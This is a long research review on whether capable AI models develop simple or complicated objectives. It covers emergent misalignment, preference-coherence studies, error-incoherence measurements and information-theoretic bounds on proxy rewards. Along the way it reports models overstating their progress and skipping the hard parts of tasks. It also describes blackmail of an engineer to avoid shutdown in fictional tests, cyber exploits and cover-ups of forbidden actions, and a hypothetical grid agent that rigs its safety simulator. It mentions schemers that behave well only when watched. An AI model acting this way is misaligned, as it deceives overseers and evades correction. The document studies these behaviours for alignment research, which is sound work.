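Models that Li and colleagues simply told to act evil behaved differently, with no consistent relation between their harmfulness and distance from the training data. The researchers conclude that emergent misalignment is not the adoption of a general evil character. Their evidence counts against a single general objective that every harmful dataset activates. It is weaker evidence against a general rule that applies across many kinds of conversation but has less effect in unfamiliar ones.

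*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the effect brittle in another way. A few good examples seemed to undo the misalignment almost at once, but mainly because the responses differed in length. When the researchers matched the lengths, they could repeatedly misalign the models and reverse the misalignment. Misalignment that training can reverse this easily looks more like a habit than an entrenched goal, although the experiment can't rule out that training replaced one shallow goal with another.

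### Patchwork motives

Deliberately harmful training is unusual, so the motives of models that people use every day may be a better guide to what training normally produces. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reports that on long tasks that were hard to check, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 skipped difficult parts, oversold what they had done and gave poor excuses for stopping early. But when asked directly whether it had followed all the instructions, a model typically admitted that it had not.

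The essay suggests that much of the models' behaviour came from "a kludge of motivations that perform well in training" rather than a single objective of appearing successful. For example, Opus 4.5 often declared a task finished just before it ran out of room for more text, perhaps because running out had been risky in training. It also tended to skip the parts where failure would be most obvious. Its quick admissions fit a mix of motivations better than a consistent effort to deceive.

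A collection of such habits probably takes longer to describe than the single objective "appear successful", which a language model can express with concepts it already has. But a habit can take less computation, because a model that habitually skips hard parts doesn't have to work out what will look successful in each new situation, as a model pursuing apparent success does. If training favours whatever makes the whole network simpler or quicker, it could produce the collection of habits even though the single objective is shorter to describe.

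The essay is based on one person's experience with demanding, atypical tasks, and it describes its own explanation as speculative. It is still useful evidence against assuming that a system that can do long tasks must have a single simple objective. Opus 4.6 stopped early less often than Opus 4.5, which may hint that more competent models have fewer motives. But the two models also differed in how much text they could handle and presumably in training, and a model that skips less work doesn't necessarily have fewer motives.

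*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) provides more controlled evidence about what training changes. Anthropic had found that its models sometimes misbehaved in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut them down. The researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI resisted very similar temptations, but this reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the transcripts also explained the AI's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and to about 1 per cent with nearly three times as much data.

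Training on three million tokens (fragments of words) of conversations in which an AI advised a person facing an ethical dilemma matched the result of training on 85 million tokens of near-copies of the test. The model trained on advice also did better in a broader audit of its behaviour, whereas training on near-copies did not reliably improve behaviour outside the test.

This is almost the reverse of emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow examples of bad behaviour affected behaviour widely. Here, training on narrow examples of good behaviour had little effect beyond them. If training always favoured the more general rule because it was shorter, both effects should have been broad. Which rule is shorter may depend on what the model has already learned. Kutasov and colleagues think the models misbehaved because their safety training hadn't covered such situations, so the models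 fell back on what they had learned from stories about AI. If so, learning to refuse one kind of temptation may have required a smaller change than learning a new view of how AIs behave. In line with this, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on stories about AIs that behaved well and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's account of how it wants Claude to behave. In one comparison, this cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. The constitution contains many principles, so the result suggests that training can at least move a model towards a complicated objective. But the model might have learned something simpler, such as imitating a conscientious character it could already portray. The lessons also did not fully carry over to how the model described itself, since it still gave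 different answers about what Claude believes and what "you" believe.

The documents a model was trained on earlier can also affect which values it learns from the same fine-tuning examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about how the models should behave, then fine-tuned them. Two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values if those documents differed. The fine-tuning examples were compatible with both sets of values, so neither the examples nor a general preference for short rules can explain the difference unless we also consider what each model had already learned.

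Models in use still misbehave at times. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems, and have tried to cover up forbidden actions. If a model behaves well in some situations and badly in others, it could have a patchwork of motives, only some of which training changed. It could also have a single fixed objective that training didn't change, and have merely learned how to behave in certain situations. Researchers would have to test behaviour in many contexts, or look inside the model, to tell these two explanations apart.

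### Models of different sizes

Almost all of these experiments varied the training data or the training method. Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, and say they have no systematic evidence about how their methods scale. Li, Dai and colleagues tested whether the same pattern appeared in several models, but not whether it changed with the models' ability.

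*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) compared twelve openly available models of different sizes and found consistent emergent misalignment in only two. The effect was concentrated in models with more than 200 billion parameters, and the correlation between size and severity was 0.67. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* found the effect in models hundreds of times smaller. These results may be compatible, because the two papers used different tests and a model can show the effect sometimes without showing it consistently.

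The severity of a model's misbehavior is also a poor measure of how complex its objective is. A larger model might misbehave more because it has a neater concept of harm, which fine-tuning can activate as a whole. That would suggest a simpler objective, at least when described using the model's own concepts. Or the larger model might just learn more from the same examples. This second explanation is plausible because Zhang and colleagues usually found that misalignment increased as a model fitted its training data more closely.

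The order in which models learn complicates the idea that general solutions are easier. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, models mastered the narrow task before they became broadly misaligned. Stopping training early prevented the misalignment in most cases and kept over 90 per cent of task performance. If the general rule were easier in every sense, models should have learned it first. Perhaps they learn a narrow skill first and move towards a general rule as training reduces the remaining errors. Or the general change may begin early but be too weak at first for the tests to detect.

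None of these studies measures how complex an objective is in models of different sizes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' design could be adapted to come close, by training small and large networks on the same mazes and recording the share of conflicts at which each one gives up the proxy. If larger networks held on to a simpler proxy for longer, that would be evidence that scale favours simple objectives. The networks would need similar training scores. Otherwise, a larger network might abandon the proxy sooner merely because it came closer to the best possible score.

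Researchers would also need a way to tell which objective a language model was pursuing. Reading its written reasoning may become less useful for this as models improve. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

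## Whether more capable models are more consistent

Researchers haven't measured how long the objectives of large models take to describe, but they have measured how consistent the models' choices and errors are. Consistency doesn't show that an agent's goal is simple. An agent with one simple goal would have little reason to contradict itself, but an agent can also follow a very complicated goal consistently. Whether models become more consistent as they improve depends on the measure.

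### Choosing between outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had 23 language models choose between two outcomes at a time. The 500 outcomes included receiving a kayak, a 10 per cent fall in global poverty and an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth. The models could answer only "A" or "B". In most of the experiments, the researchers asked a model each question ten times. They also swapped the order of the options, because some models tend to favour one of the letters.

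A model doesn't always give the same answer, so the researchers couldn't simply read off a ranking. They fitted a Thurstonian model, a statistical method that treats an outcome's utility as a random draw from a bell curve. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which measures how widely the draws spread. The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

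where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the two averages differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the language model should choose the better outcome about 84 per cent of the time.

The larger the language model, the more accurately the fitted utilities predicted its choices. Mazeika and colleagues also estimated how often a model's preferences among three outcomes formed a cycle, in which it preferred the first to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first. In the largest models, this happened in fewer than 1 per cent of triples. Choosing by coin toss would produce cycles in a quarter of triples, because two of the eight possible patterns are cycles. Larger models also chose more decisively, and the value they put on a gamble was closer to the average utility of its possible results.

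Money-pump arguments give us reason to expect this of competent agents, but some of the improvement with size may simply come from understanding the options better. A model that barely understands the options will rank them haphazardly, whatever its preferences.

Some inconsistency remained. When GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it chose whichever option was labelled A. It reliably chose the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that the model expresses indifference by always answering "A", and treating such answers as ties made the fitted utilities more accurate. This reading is reasonable, but averaging over the two orders of the options also removes a real inconsistency from the data before anyone counts cycles. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found both patterns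 in choices between investments. Between 95.7 and 100 per cent of the preferences it tested were free of cycles, yet all but one of the open-weight models tended to favour the first option on the menu. The models also violated the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition that adding a third option shouldn't change which of the first two an agent prefers.

On one measure, larger models looked more like people in a way economists usually count as inconsistent. Mazeika and colleagues offered models $1,000 now or a different sum up to five years later. The larger the model, the better a hyperbolic curve described its choices. Suppose an agent divides each sum by 1 + 0.1t, where t is the delay in months. It prefers $1,000 now to $1,200 in three months, which it values at about $923. But if both payments are delayed by a year, it prefers the $1,200, which it values at $480, to the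 $1,000, which it values at about $455. If it applies the same formula once that year has passed, it will switch to the $1,000. So an agent whose preferences contain no cycles at any one time can still reverse its own plans.

### Consistent rankings that follow no rule

Recording a random ranking of the 500 outcomes takes log₂ 500! bits, or about 3,770, while an alphabetical ranking can be described in one sentence. Both rankings are transitive, meaning they contain no cycles.

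The Thurstonian fit doesn't distinguish these two rankings either. If someone shuffled a model's utilities at random among the 500 outcomes, so that, for example, the kayak got the utility of the fall in poverty, the preferences would have as few cycles as before and the fit would be just as good. But the utilities would no longer have any connection to what the outcomes mean, and evidence about simplicity has to come from that connection.

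*Utility Engineering* contains some evidence of this kind. When outcomes differed only in quantity, such as the number of lives saved in a country, the utilities often followed the curve

U(N) = a ln N + b.

Two numbers, a and b, then describe the value of any quantity N of that good. This simplifies the description, although the researchers dropped goods that fitted the curve badly, and each good still needs its own a and b. GPT-4o's curves implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and no obvious short principle would generate a table of such exchange rates.

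Mazeika and colleagues also trained linear probes, which estimate an outcome's utility from a weighted sum of the signals inside a model. The probes were more accurate on larger models, so utility seems easier to compute from a large model's own concepts. This may mean that K(U|W), the length of the goal's description given what the model knows, falls as models grow, but an accurate probe isn't necessarily a short description, because it needs a weight for every signal in a layer and a large model has thousands of signals per layer.

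Larger models' utilities were also more similar to each other, which Mazeika and colleagues attribute to overlapping training data. The models could be converging on a simple goal or on the complicated mix of values in human writing. Given the exchange rates, the second seems more likely.

### Better versions of the same outcome

A utility function that fits one list of choices might not fit new choices. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tested this by making outcomes better or worse. If a model prefers A to B, it should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B.

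They took statements from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had an AI, Claude Opus 4.6, write three worse and three better versions of each, forming a seven-step ladder. A ladder about a generator might run from a very poor generator to an excellent one. After people had revised some of the ladders, another AI, GPT-5.5, checked that the steps were in a clear order, and 100 ladders passed. The researchers then had each model choose between every step and each of the same 30 fixed statements, 20 times per pair. This gave 3,000 curves per model, each showing how often the model chose each of a ladder's seven versions over one fixed statement.

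Strict monotonicity is the share of curves that never fall from one step to the next. A curve that runs 10, 20, 35, 50, 48, 75 and 90 per cent does not count because it drops from 50 to 48. The table gives this share, and the share of curves with a statistically significant trend, for three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, each answering either at once or after reasoning.

| GPT-5.4 version | Never falls, no reasoning | Never falls, reasoning | Significant trend, no reasoning | Significant trend, reasoning |
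|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| Standard (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |

Reasoning raised strict monotonicity at every size of GPT-5.4, but the largest version scored lower than the middle one both with and without reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model from 2024, scored 60.0 per cent without reasoning, slightly above the largest GPT-5.4 with it. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one, may make the small model more consistent, and they note that distillation makes the effect of size hard to isolate. Reasoning lowered the score of another model, GLM-4.5, from 79.5 to 70.7 per cent.

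The models could identify which versions were better. The largest GPT-5.4 picked the better of two steps on the same ladder at least 99 per cent of the time. It failed only when it compared the steps with something else.

These results conflict less with the rarity of cycles than they seem to. A curve has six steps and fails if any step goes down. If the steps were independent, a score of 58.6 per cent would mean that about 8.5 per cent of steps went down. Most curves also lay close to some rising curve. Three outcomes picked at random from a varied list usually differ a great deal in value, whereas neighbouring steps on a ladder differ only slightly. A model with a roughly stable ranking could therefore produce very few cycles and still fail many ladders.

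Strict monotonicity also has a weakness, because a flat curve passes. If a model would rather prevent a war than receive even the best generator, it never chooses the generator and its curve stays at zero. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score, 80.1 per cent, but its average curve was notably flat, and only 58.0 per cent of its curves showed a significant trend, the lowest share of any model. Reasoning also reduced the share of significant trends in all three GPT-5.4 versions. Reasoning may therefore appear to help partly because it makes models more decisive, leaving fewer close choices in which a curve could dip. A version of GLM-4.5 not trained for chat scored only 10.1 per cent, although its curves rose quite smoothly. Its score was based on the exact probabilities it gave to each answer, so even a tiny dip would have counted.

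Models were most consistent about life and species and least consistent about religion and personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues think the difference may reflect real disagreement in the training data. That is plausible, but the comparison uses only four ladders about life and species, three about personal freedom and one about religion.

Unlike a count of cycles, the ladder test provides some evidence about simplicity, because an agent can pass it only if its values follow the meaning of the statements. An arbitrary ranking of all 700 statements on the ladders takes about 5,610 bits to specify. If the agent's knowledge of the world already supplies the order within each ladder, a ranking that respects every ladder saves log₂ 7!, or about 12.3 bits, per ladder, which still leaves about 4,380 bits. An agent with a perfect score could therefore still have very complicated values, because the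 100 ladders could interleave in almost any way.

### One ranking or several

Varying answers don't by themselves show that a model lacks a ranking. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) points out that a rational agent with a fixed ranking may sometimes make errors, so researchers need a standard for how much such an agent's answers could vary.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) applies one such standard. Suppose an agent gives each option a single score and compares the scores after adding the same kind of random noise to each. If it chooses the first option over the second 70 per cent of the time, and the second over the third 80 per cent of the time, it should choose the first over the third at least 80 per cent of the time. On every set of questions, every model broke this rule significantly more often than chance would explain.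 Mazeika and colleagues' method can accommodate some of these violations because it lets the noise differ between options. But a mixture of several rankings predicted the models' choices better than one ranking did.

A mixture of rankings is less consistent than a single ranking and usually takes longer to describe. Two unrelated rankings of 500 outcomes take about 7,530 bits to describe, plus a rule for when each applies. If larger models relied on fewer rankings, their preferences might become simpler in this respect, even if each ranking stayed just as complicated.

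Cycles are also more common in some tasks than in others. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) had models judge long answers to questions and found cycles in 4.7 per cent of testable cases for GPT-4o, 12.2 per cent for Llama 4 and 15.3 per cent for Gemini 2.5. The last two models are newer than GPT-4o, so progress in general ability didn't bring fewer cycles here. However, judging which of two answers is better partly tests skill, and a judge can contradict itself without having conflicting goals. The same caution applies to *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026), which asked models how much a given person would pay for various items. No single utility function reproduced the answers, but these were estimates of someone else's preferences.

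### Whether the preferences guide behaviour

A ranking that appears in forced choices might not be an objective, because an objective has to affect what an agent does. Mazeika and colleagues looked for such an effect by asking open questions, such as which single painting a model would save from a fire, though answering these is still close to stating a preference. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time, and smaller models did so less often.

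Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tried a more demanding test in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They first repeated the forced choices with seven newer models and got similar results. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices left out of the fit. Then they gave the models writing tasks, including essays and translations, framed as a competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low. Other AI models judged the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake.

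The models' own rankings of ordinary outcomes had no detectable effect on their work. Entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the decided comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. The tasks left room for improvement, since entries won 76.8 per cent of the time when the prompt urged the model to do well. Consequences could still affect the work, as models wrote worse entries when success would fund something plainly harmful.

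One possible reason is that developers train assistants to do good work regardless of who benefits. Such a model might care about the outcomes without letting this affect an essay. Even so, the result shows that a consistent ranking is not enough to infer a goal that the model pursues. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that models gave more weight to a partner's payoff and to the environment when answering standard preference questions than when playing strategic games. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), preferences inferred from choices under uncertainty described models' later actions much better than the models' stated preferences did. A model's actions are therefore probably better evidence than its opinions of how complicated its objectives are.

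### A survey of hot messes

In 2023 the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed that more intelligent agents are less coherent, or "more of a hot mess". People pursue conflicting aims and sabotage their own plans, and it isn't clear that the cleverest people do so less. He tested the idea with a small survey, described in *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026). Four people listed 60 entities: AI models, other living things, well-known humans, and organisations. Five raters sorted all 60 by intelligence and six others sorted them by coherence, so no rater could build in a link between the two.

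Within each group, the entities that one set of raters judged more intelligent tended to be the ones the other set judged less coherent. The raters largely agreed about intelligence but often disagreed widely about coherence.

The wording of the question may explain some of the disagreement. Raters had to consider both how well an entity's behaviour could be explained as optimising "a single fixed utility function" and how free the entity was from "self-undermining behavior". These are different properties. A sea anemone has few aims and rarely defeats them. A large charity may run hundreds of projects for different reasons without any of them interfering with another. A rater who thought mainly about a single goal would judge the charity incoherent, while one who thought mainly about self-sabotage would judge it coherent.

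If most raters had a single goal in mind, the survey suggests that people see more intelligent entities as having more complicated objectives. That would be weak evidence against the view that competence simplifies goals. But Sohl-Dickstein acknowledged that raters may find an intelligent animal's plans harder to understand and mistake this for incoherence. He also noted that an agent could become more effective while becoming less coherent, if its abilities grew faster than its coherence fell.

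### Errors that vary and errors that repeat

Hägele and colleagues, who include Sohl-Dickstein, replaced opinions with measurements. They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. Error-incoherence is the share that comes from variance:

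error-incoherence = variance / error.

The measure is 0 if the model makes exactly the same mistake every time, and it approaches 1 if its answers scatter around the correct answer.

One version of the measure uses squared differences between probabilities. Suppose the right answer to a question is A. A model that always answers B has a squared bias of 2 and no variance, so its error-incoherence is 0. If it answers A and B half the time each, the squared bias and the variance are both 0.5, and error-incoherence is 0.5. If it answers A nine times in ten and B otherwise, the squared bias is 0.02 and the variance is 0.18, so error-incoherence is 0.9. The only mistake in all three cases is B, so a model can score high even when all its mistakes are the same, if it makes them only occasionally.

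The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open-weight models, all from 2025. The tasks included answering multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, fixing real software, and answering questions about safety, such as whether the model would accept being switched off. On some safety questions, Sonnet 4 changed its answer on almost every attempt.

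In nearly every comparison, error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or, in the software tasks, with the number of actions. Harder questions take longer, so difficulty could explain this. To check, Hägele and colleagues divided each question's attempts at the median reasoning length for that question. The longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence, although both groups were about equally accurate.

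This is good evidence of an association, but it doesn't show that longer thinking makes a model less consistent. For many questions, a long chain of argument may support more of the possible answers than a short one. The association would then come from the questions. In most cases, giving a model a larger reasoning budget instead slightly lowered error-incoherence, perhaps because the model had more chances to notice and correct its mistakes.

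Combining several attempts also reduced error-incoherence. Averaging n independent answers divides the variance by n and leaves the bias unchanged. If variance and squared bias start out equal, averaging four answers lowers error-incoherence from 50 to 20 per cent. An agent can do this with an exam question but usually not with an action in the world, since it can't repeat an irreversible step and average the results.

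### The effect of model size

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on every group of general-knowledge questions. On easy questions, their remaining errors also became more consistent. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed about the same or rose with size, though this trend was noisy. Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models showed broadly similar patterns, except that Llama 3's error-incoherence did not rise with size on the hardest general-knowledge questions.

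A model's error-incoherence can rise even as the model becomes more consistent in absolute terms. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.30, and a large one has 0.05 and 0.15. The large model's variance is half the small model's and its total error is a third, but its error-incoherence is 75 per cent instead of 50 because bias fell faster than variance.

The same thing happened in an artificial task where Hägele and colleagues controlled the objective. They wrote a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function of four variables. They then trained networks with between about 47,000 and 5 million parameters to imitate its steps, and had each network generate its own steps from thousands of starting points. As the networks got larger, they ended up closer to the lowest point, and their bias fell much faster than their variance.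 Hägele and colleagues conclude that models learn the right objective before they learn to pursue it reliably.

The experiment supports this for networks that copy an optimiser, but it gives little evidence about where objectives come from. Every network imitated a program with the same very simple goal, so none could learn a simpler or more complicated one. Each network also always took its most probable step, so the variance came from the different starting points and not from repeated attempts at the same problem.

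### The dispute over what errors reveal

Hägele and colleagues expect, based on these results, that the failures of advanced AI systems will look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a goal nobody intended. Critics objected that error-incoherence has little to do with whether a system has coherent goals. A broken program that gives the same wrong answer to every question scores 0, the lowest possible incoherence. A system with a squared bias of one in a million and a variance of one in a thousand scores 99.9 per cent, although it almost never fails.

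The critics also argued that competence at long tasks already requires consistency. If a task has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it, a system that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time finishes about 37 per cent of its attempts, while one that gets 99.9 per cent right finishes about 90 per cent. AI companies are working hard to lengthen the tasks their systems can finish, and error-incoherence doesn't count the consistency of successful attempts. Variation also isn't always a fault. The best strategy in rock-paper-scissors is to choose at random, so a perfect player would look inconsistent.

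Another objection is that bias can come from inability rather than from a different objective. A small network that misses the bottom of the bowl in the same direction every time has a large bias, even if the bottom is its objective. A fall in bias with size may therefore show only that larger networks are better at the task. Critics also thought the original summary of the work gave too much weight to the cases where larger models scored worse, since error-incoherence fell with size or stayed the same in most comparisons.

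Hägele and colleagues accepted part of this criticism. They renamed their measure from "incoherence" to "error-incoherence" because the original name suggested more than they had measured, and they conceded that some of their claims about alignment had been too strong. Their revised summary describes the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent, and calls the rise in error-incoherence with longer reasoning their most robust finding. They add that the method needs tasks with a known right answer, which limits what it can show about open-ended or hidden goals.

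They stood by the general approach. Developers try hard to reduce the total error of their systems but put little effort into changing how much of it is bias and how much is variance, so it is useful to ask which will remain. They think that if a system consistently pursued a hidden goal, the resulting errors would show up as bias, and that if most of the remaining error is variance, a wrong goal is less likely to persist across copies of a model or over time. They also think that trends measured on real systems predict future ones better than thought experiments do.

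The reply about hidden goals works only if the goal affects behaviour during the test. A schemer that answers correctly whenever it might be observed shows neither bias nor variance until it stops doing so. The example of the model that answers B one time in ten raises a similar problem, because a rare but purposeful failure counts mostly as variance. Hägele and colleagues make an exception for badly chosen training objectives. If developers reward the wrong thing, better training brings a model closer to it, and consistent mistakes may eventually make up most of the model's errors.

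A model with a complicated objective can also look inconsistent. In the multiple-choice tests, the worked examples in the prompt changed between attempts. A model that followed a long but fixed list of rules, some of which depended on details of those examples, would give different answers on different attempts. The measure would count these differences as variance, even though the model followed its rules perfectly. The patchwork of habits that Redwood Research described in Claude might produce errors like this. High error-incoherence could therefore come from random mistakes in pursuing a simple objective or from reliably following a very complicated one. Separating the two would take tests that repeat exactly the same prompt and then change one detail at a time.

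## How much an objective must specify as capability grows

Many AI safety researchers think a capable agent's objective would have to be long to lead to good results, because human values are complicated.

*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes a thought experiment in which someone whose mother is in a burning building owns an Outcome Pump, a machine that can bring about almost any physically possible outcome but does not understand English. The user sets it to maximise the mother's distance from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If the user rules out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. Each correction excludes one bad outcome, and nobody can foresee all the others. Yudkowsky concludes that a description of all the judgements a person would make is finite but not small.

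The same short wish would be harmless if the machine could only carry her out the front door or the back. It fails because the machine has many more options.

Arbital's *Complexity of value* divides the thesis into three claims: human values consist of many independent facts that no simple rule generates, attempts to reduce them to one elegant principle fail, and values are fragile. An AI with 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte specification might achieve none of the value instead of 95 per cent, since the missing bytes might be the ones that require someone to be conscious to enjoy the good life. LessWrong's *Complexity of value* compares this to getting nine digits of a ten-digit phone number right, which doesn't connect you to someone 90 per cent like your friend.

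The evidence for the first claim includes the philosopher William Frankena's list of things people value for their own sake, such as truth, beauty, friendship, freedom and adventure. A powerful agent that wanted only happiness would not need freedom, because it could make a vast number of brains and keep each one as happy as possible. If people valued everything on the list only as a means to happiness, they would find nothing lacking in that future. An extreme hedonic utilitarian would find nothing lacking, but anyone who does must value something besides happiness.

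The argument for the second claim is weaker. Arbital points out that hardly any 1,000-byte strings can be compressed much. That is true of strings picked at random, but evolution and culture produced human values and may have left regularities in them that a short description could exploit.

A long objective isn't necessarily fragile either. If the heating controller with 10,000 rooms scores a point for each correct room and loses 5 per cent of its list of settings, it can guess the missing ones and still get about 97.5 per cent right. Values are fragile when one part is worthless without another, or when an agent can sacrifice whatever its objective leaves out.

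### Pointing to values a model already represents

The thesis applies only to objectives that programmers write out in full, not to what Arbital calls "meta" solutions, in which an AI learns what people value by studying or asking them. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023) argues that language models have made one such solution much more realistic. GPT-4 could already tell good outcomes from bad ones nearly as well as an average person, and would state its judgement when asked. A few lines of code that ask such a model whether each outcome is good could then serve as a value function, so human values would have a short description given the model.

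Yudkowsky replied that he had never doubted that a superintelligence could predict human judgements. He thinks the difficulty is getting an AI to prefer what people value, and that complexity makes that target smaller. Barnett agrees that this is a separate problem and says he was addressing only how to write down a usable function.

Another critic observed that it would also take little code to dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers what is good. Defenders replied that a built-in model, unlike a stranger, could follow all of the AI's reasoning at the AI's own speed. That is a real advantage, but the example still shows that the quality of a short pointer depends on what it points to. Both the stranger and the model would probably judge everyday cases well, but a powerful agent that maximised their approval would search for the unusual cases they get wrong.

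In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) measured how much information it takes to direct a model towards a task. They define a task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it. The program can use the model's weights, which don't count towards its length. As with K, they could only find upper limits. They did this by building programs from compressed prompts, training examples or small add-ons to the model, and counting the bits.

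Three open models trained only to predict text solved between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the largest model's score to 72.2 per cent, and a program about 275 times as long raised it to 78.4 per cent. The smallest model needed a program of about six gigabytes before its score levelled off, but after its developers had trained it further, it needed about 10,000 bits.

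This supports the idea that pointing to an objective can take little information, with two reservations. The further training included examples of the same kind of problem, so developers had already supplied some of the information. Also, the tasks were mathematics, translation and following instructions, and the scores were averages over ordinary inputs. A pointer to human values might do equally well on average and still fail in the cases that a strong optimiser would seek out.

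### True and proxy rewards

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information an objective needs if a highly capable agent is to pursue it safely. Their model has three main parts:

- The true reward r\* gives each outcome a number between −1 and 1, according to how much the designer wants it.
- The proxy reward r̂ is the objective that the agent actually maximises.
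- The environment ρ\* gives the probability of each outcome under each policy.

The agent knows the environment completely and adopts the policy with the highest average proxy reward. Both rewards are consequentialist, meaning they depend only on the outcome, not on how the agent brought it about.

The mutual information I(r\*; r̂) is the number of bits that the proxy reveals, on average, about the true reward. Suppose the designer sends the agent a message of k bits, such as a compressed set of human choices, and the agent builds the proxy from it. The proxy can't contain more information about the designer's wishes than the message did, so

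k ≥ I(r\*; r̂).

Mutual information is different from complexity. An agent's objective could be to paint a million tiles black or white to match a million coin tosses. The shortest description of that objective would almost certainly be about a million bits long, but its mutual information with the true reward would be zero, because the tosses don't depend on what people want. Marklund and colleagues give the example of a neural network with random parameters that scores camera images, which would be a very complicated but entirely uninformative reward function.

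A short description does limit how much information an objective can convey. Fewer than 2^(n+1) objectives have descriptions of n bits or less, so a designer choosing only among them conveys less than n + 1 bits. If a safe objective must convey a million bits of relevant information, a 1,000-bit objective is too short, while a two-million-bit objective is long enough but may still lack the relevant information.

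### What counts as a catastrophe

Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparison with what an agent could achieve under two kinds of ignorance. In one, the agent's policy is chosen without any information about the environment or the true reward. A humanoid robot controlled by a random network, for example, would probably fall over and lie there. The contemporary value, V₀, is the best average true reward such a policy can achieve, which is roughly the value of leaving things as they are.

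An agent may also understand the environment perfectly but maximise a reward function unrelated to the true one. A superintelligent robot with a random reward network would rearrange the world to produce whatever images scored highly. The best average true reward in this case is the primordial value V̄, with a standard deviation of σ̄. Marklund and colleagues assume that V̄ isn't negative and expect it to be close to zero, far below V₀.

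Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V† between V̄ + σ̄/2 and V₀. So "catastrophe" here means doing worse than some level a useless agent could reach, and it need not mean human extinction.

One example is an agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. An incompetent agent would struggle to get a single change accepted. A highly capable one rewarded for fewer outages and for passing simulated safety tests might loosen the limits that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator so that the tests still pass. This could cause a huge blackout.

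### The lower bound

The main theorem has three conditions:

- Apart from what it reveals about the true reward, the proxy carries no information about the environment.
- The true reward is independent of which probability distributions over outcomes the agent can bring about.
- The true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, so knowing the value of one outcome is no help in judging another.

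If these hold, any proxy that keeps average performance at or above V† must satisfy

I(r\*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × D, where D = V† log₂(V†/b) + (1 − V†) log₂((1 − V†)/(1 − b)).

Here b is V̄ + σ̄/2. To find p, we take each outcome, work out the highest probability with which an agent that knows the environment could produce it, and average that probability over the environments the agent might face. The largest of these averages is p.

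Suppose V† is 0.5 and b is 0.001. Then D is about 4 bits. If no particular outcome has more than a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the designer must supply at least four million bits, or about 500 kilobytes. At one in a trillion, the minimum is about 500 gigabytes.

A simple case explains the factor 1/p. The agent will face one of 1,000 situations, each with its own list of possible outcomes. The designer doesn't know which situation it will be, but the agent will find out and choose the outcome on that situation's list with the highest proxy reward. For the agent to do well on average, the proxy has to put good outcomes at the top of most lists. Information about one list doesn't help with the others, so the total required is about 1,000 times D.

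Marklund and colleagues suggest that a coding agent's objective might need to specify millions or billions of terabytes. They reason that one outcome, a full record of future requests, data and logs, could take terabytes to specify, and that the designer would need to specify a huge number of outcomes to cover different contingencies. This estimate seems too high, because D depends on the bits needed to single out a safe outcome, not the bits needed to write it out in full. If one outcome in a trillion is safe, singling one out takes about 40 bits, however long the record is.

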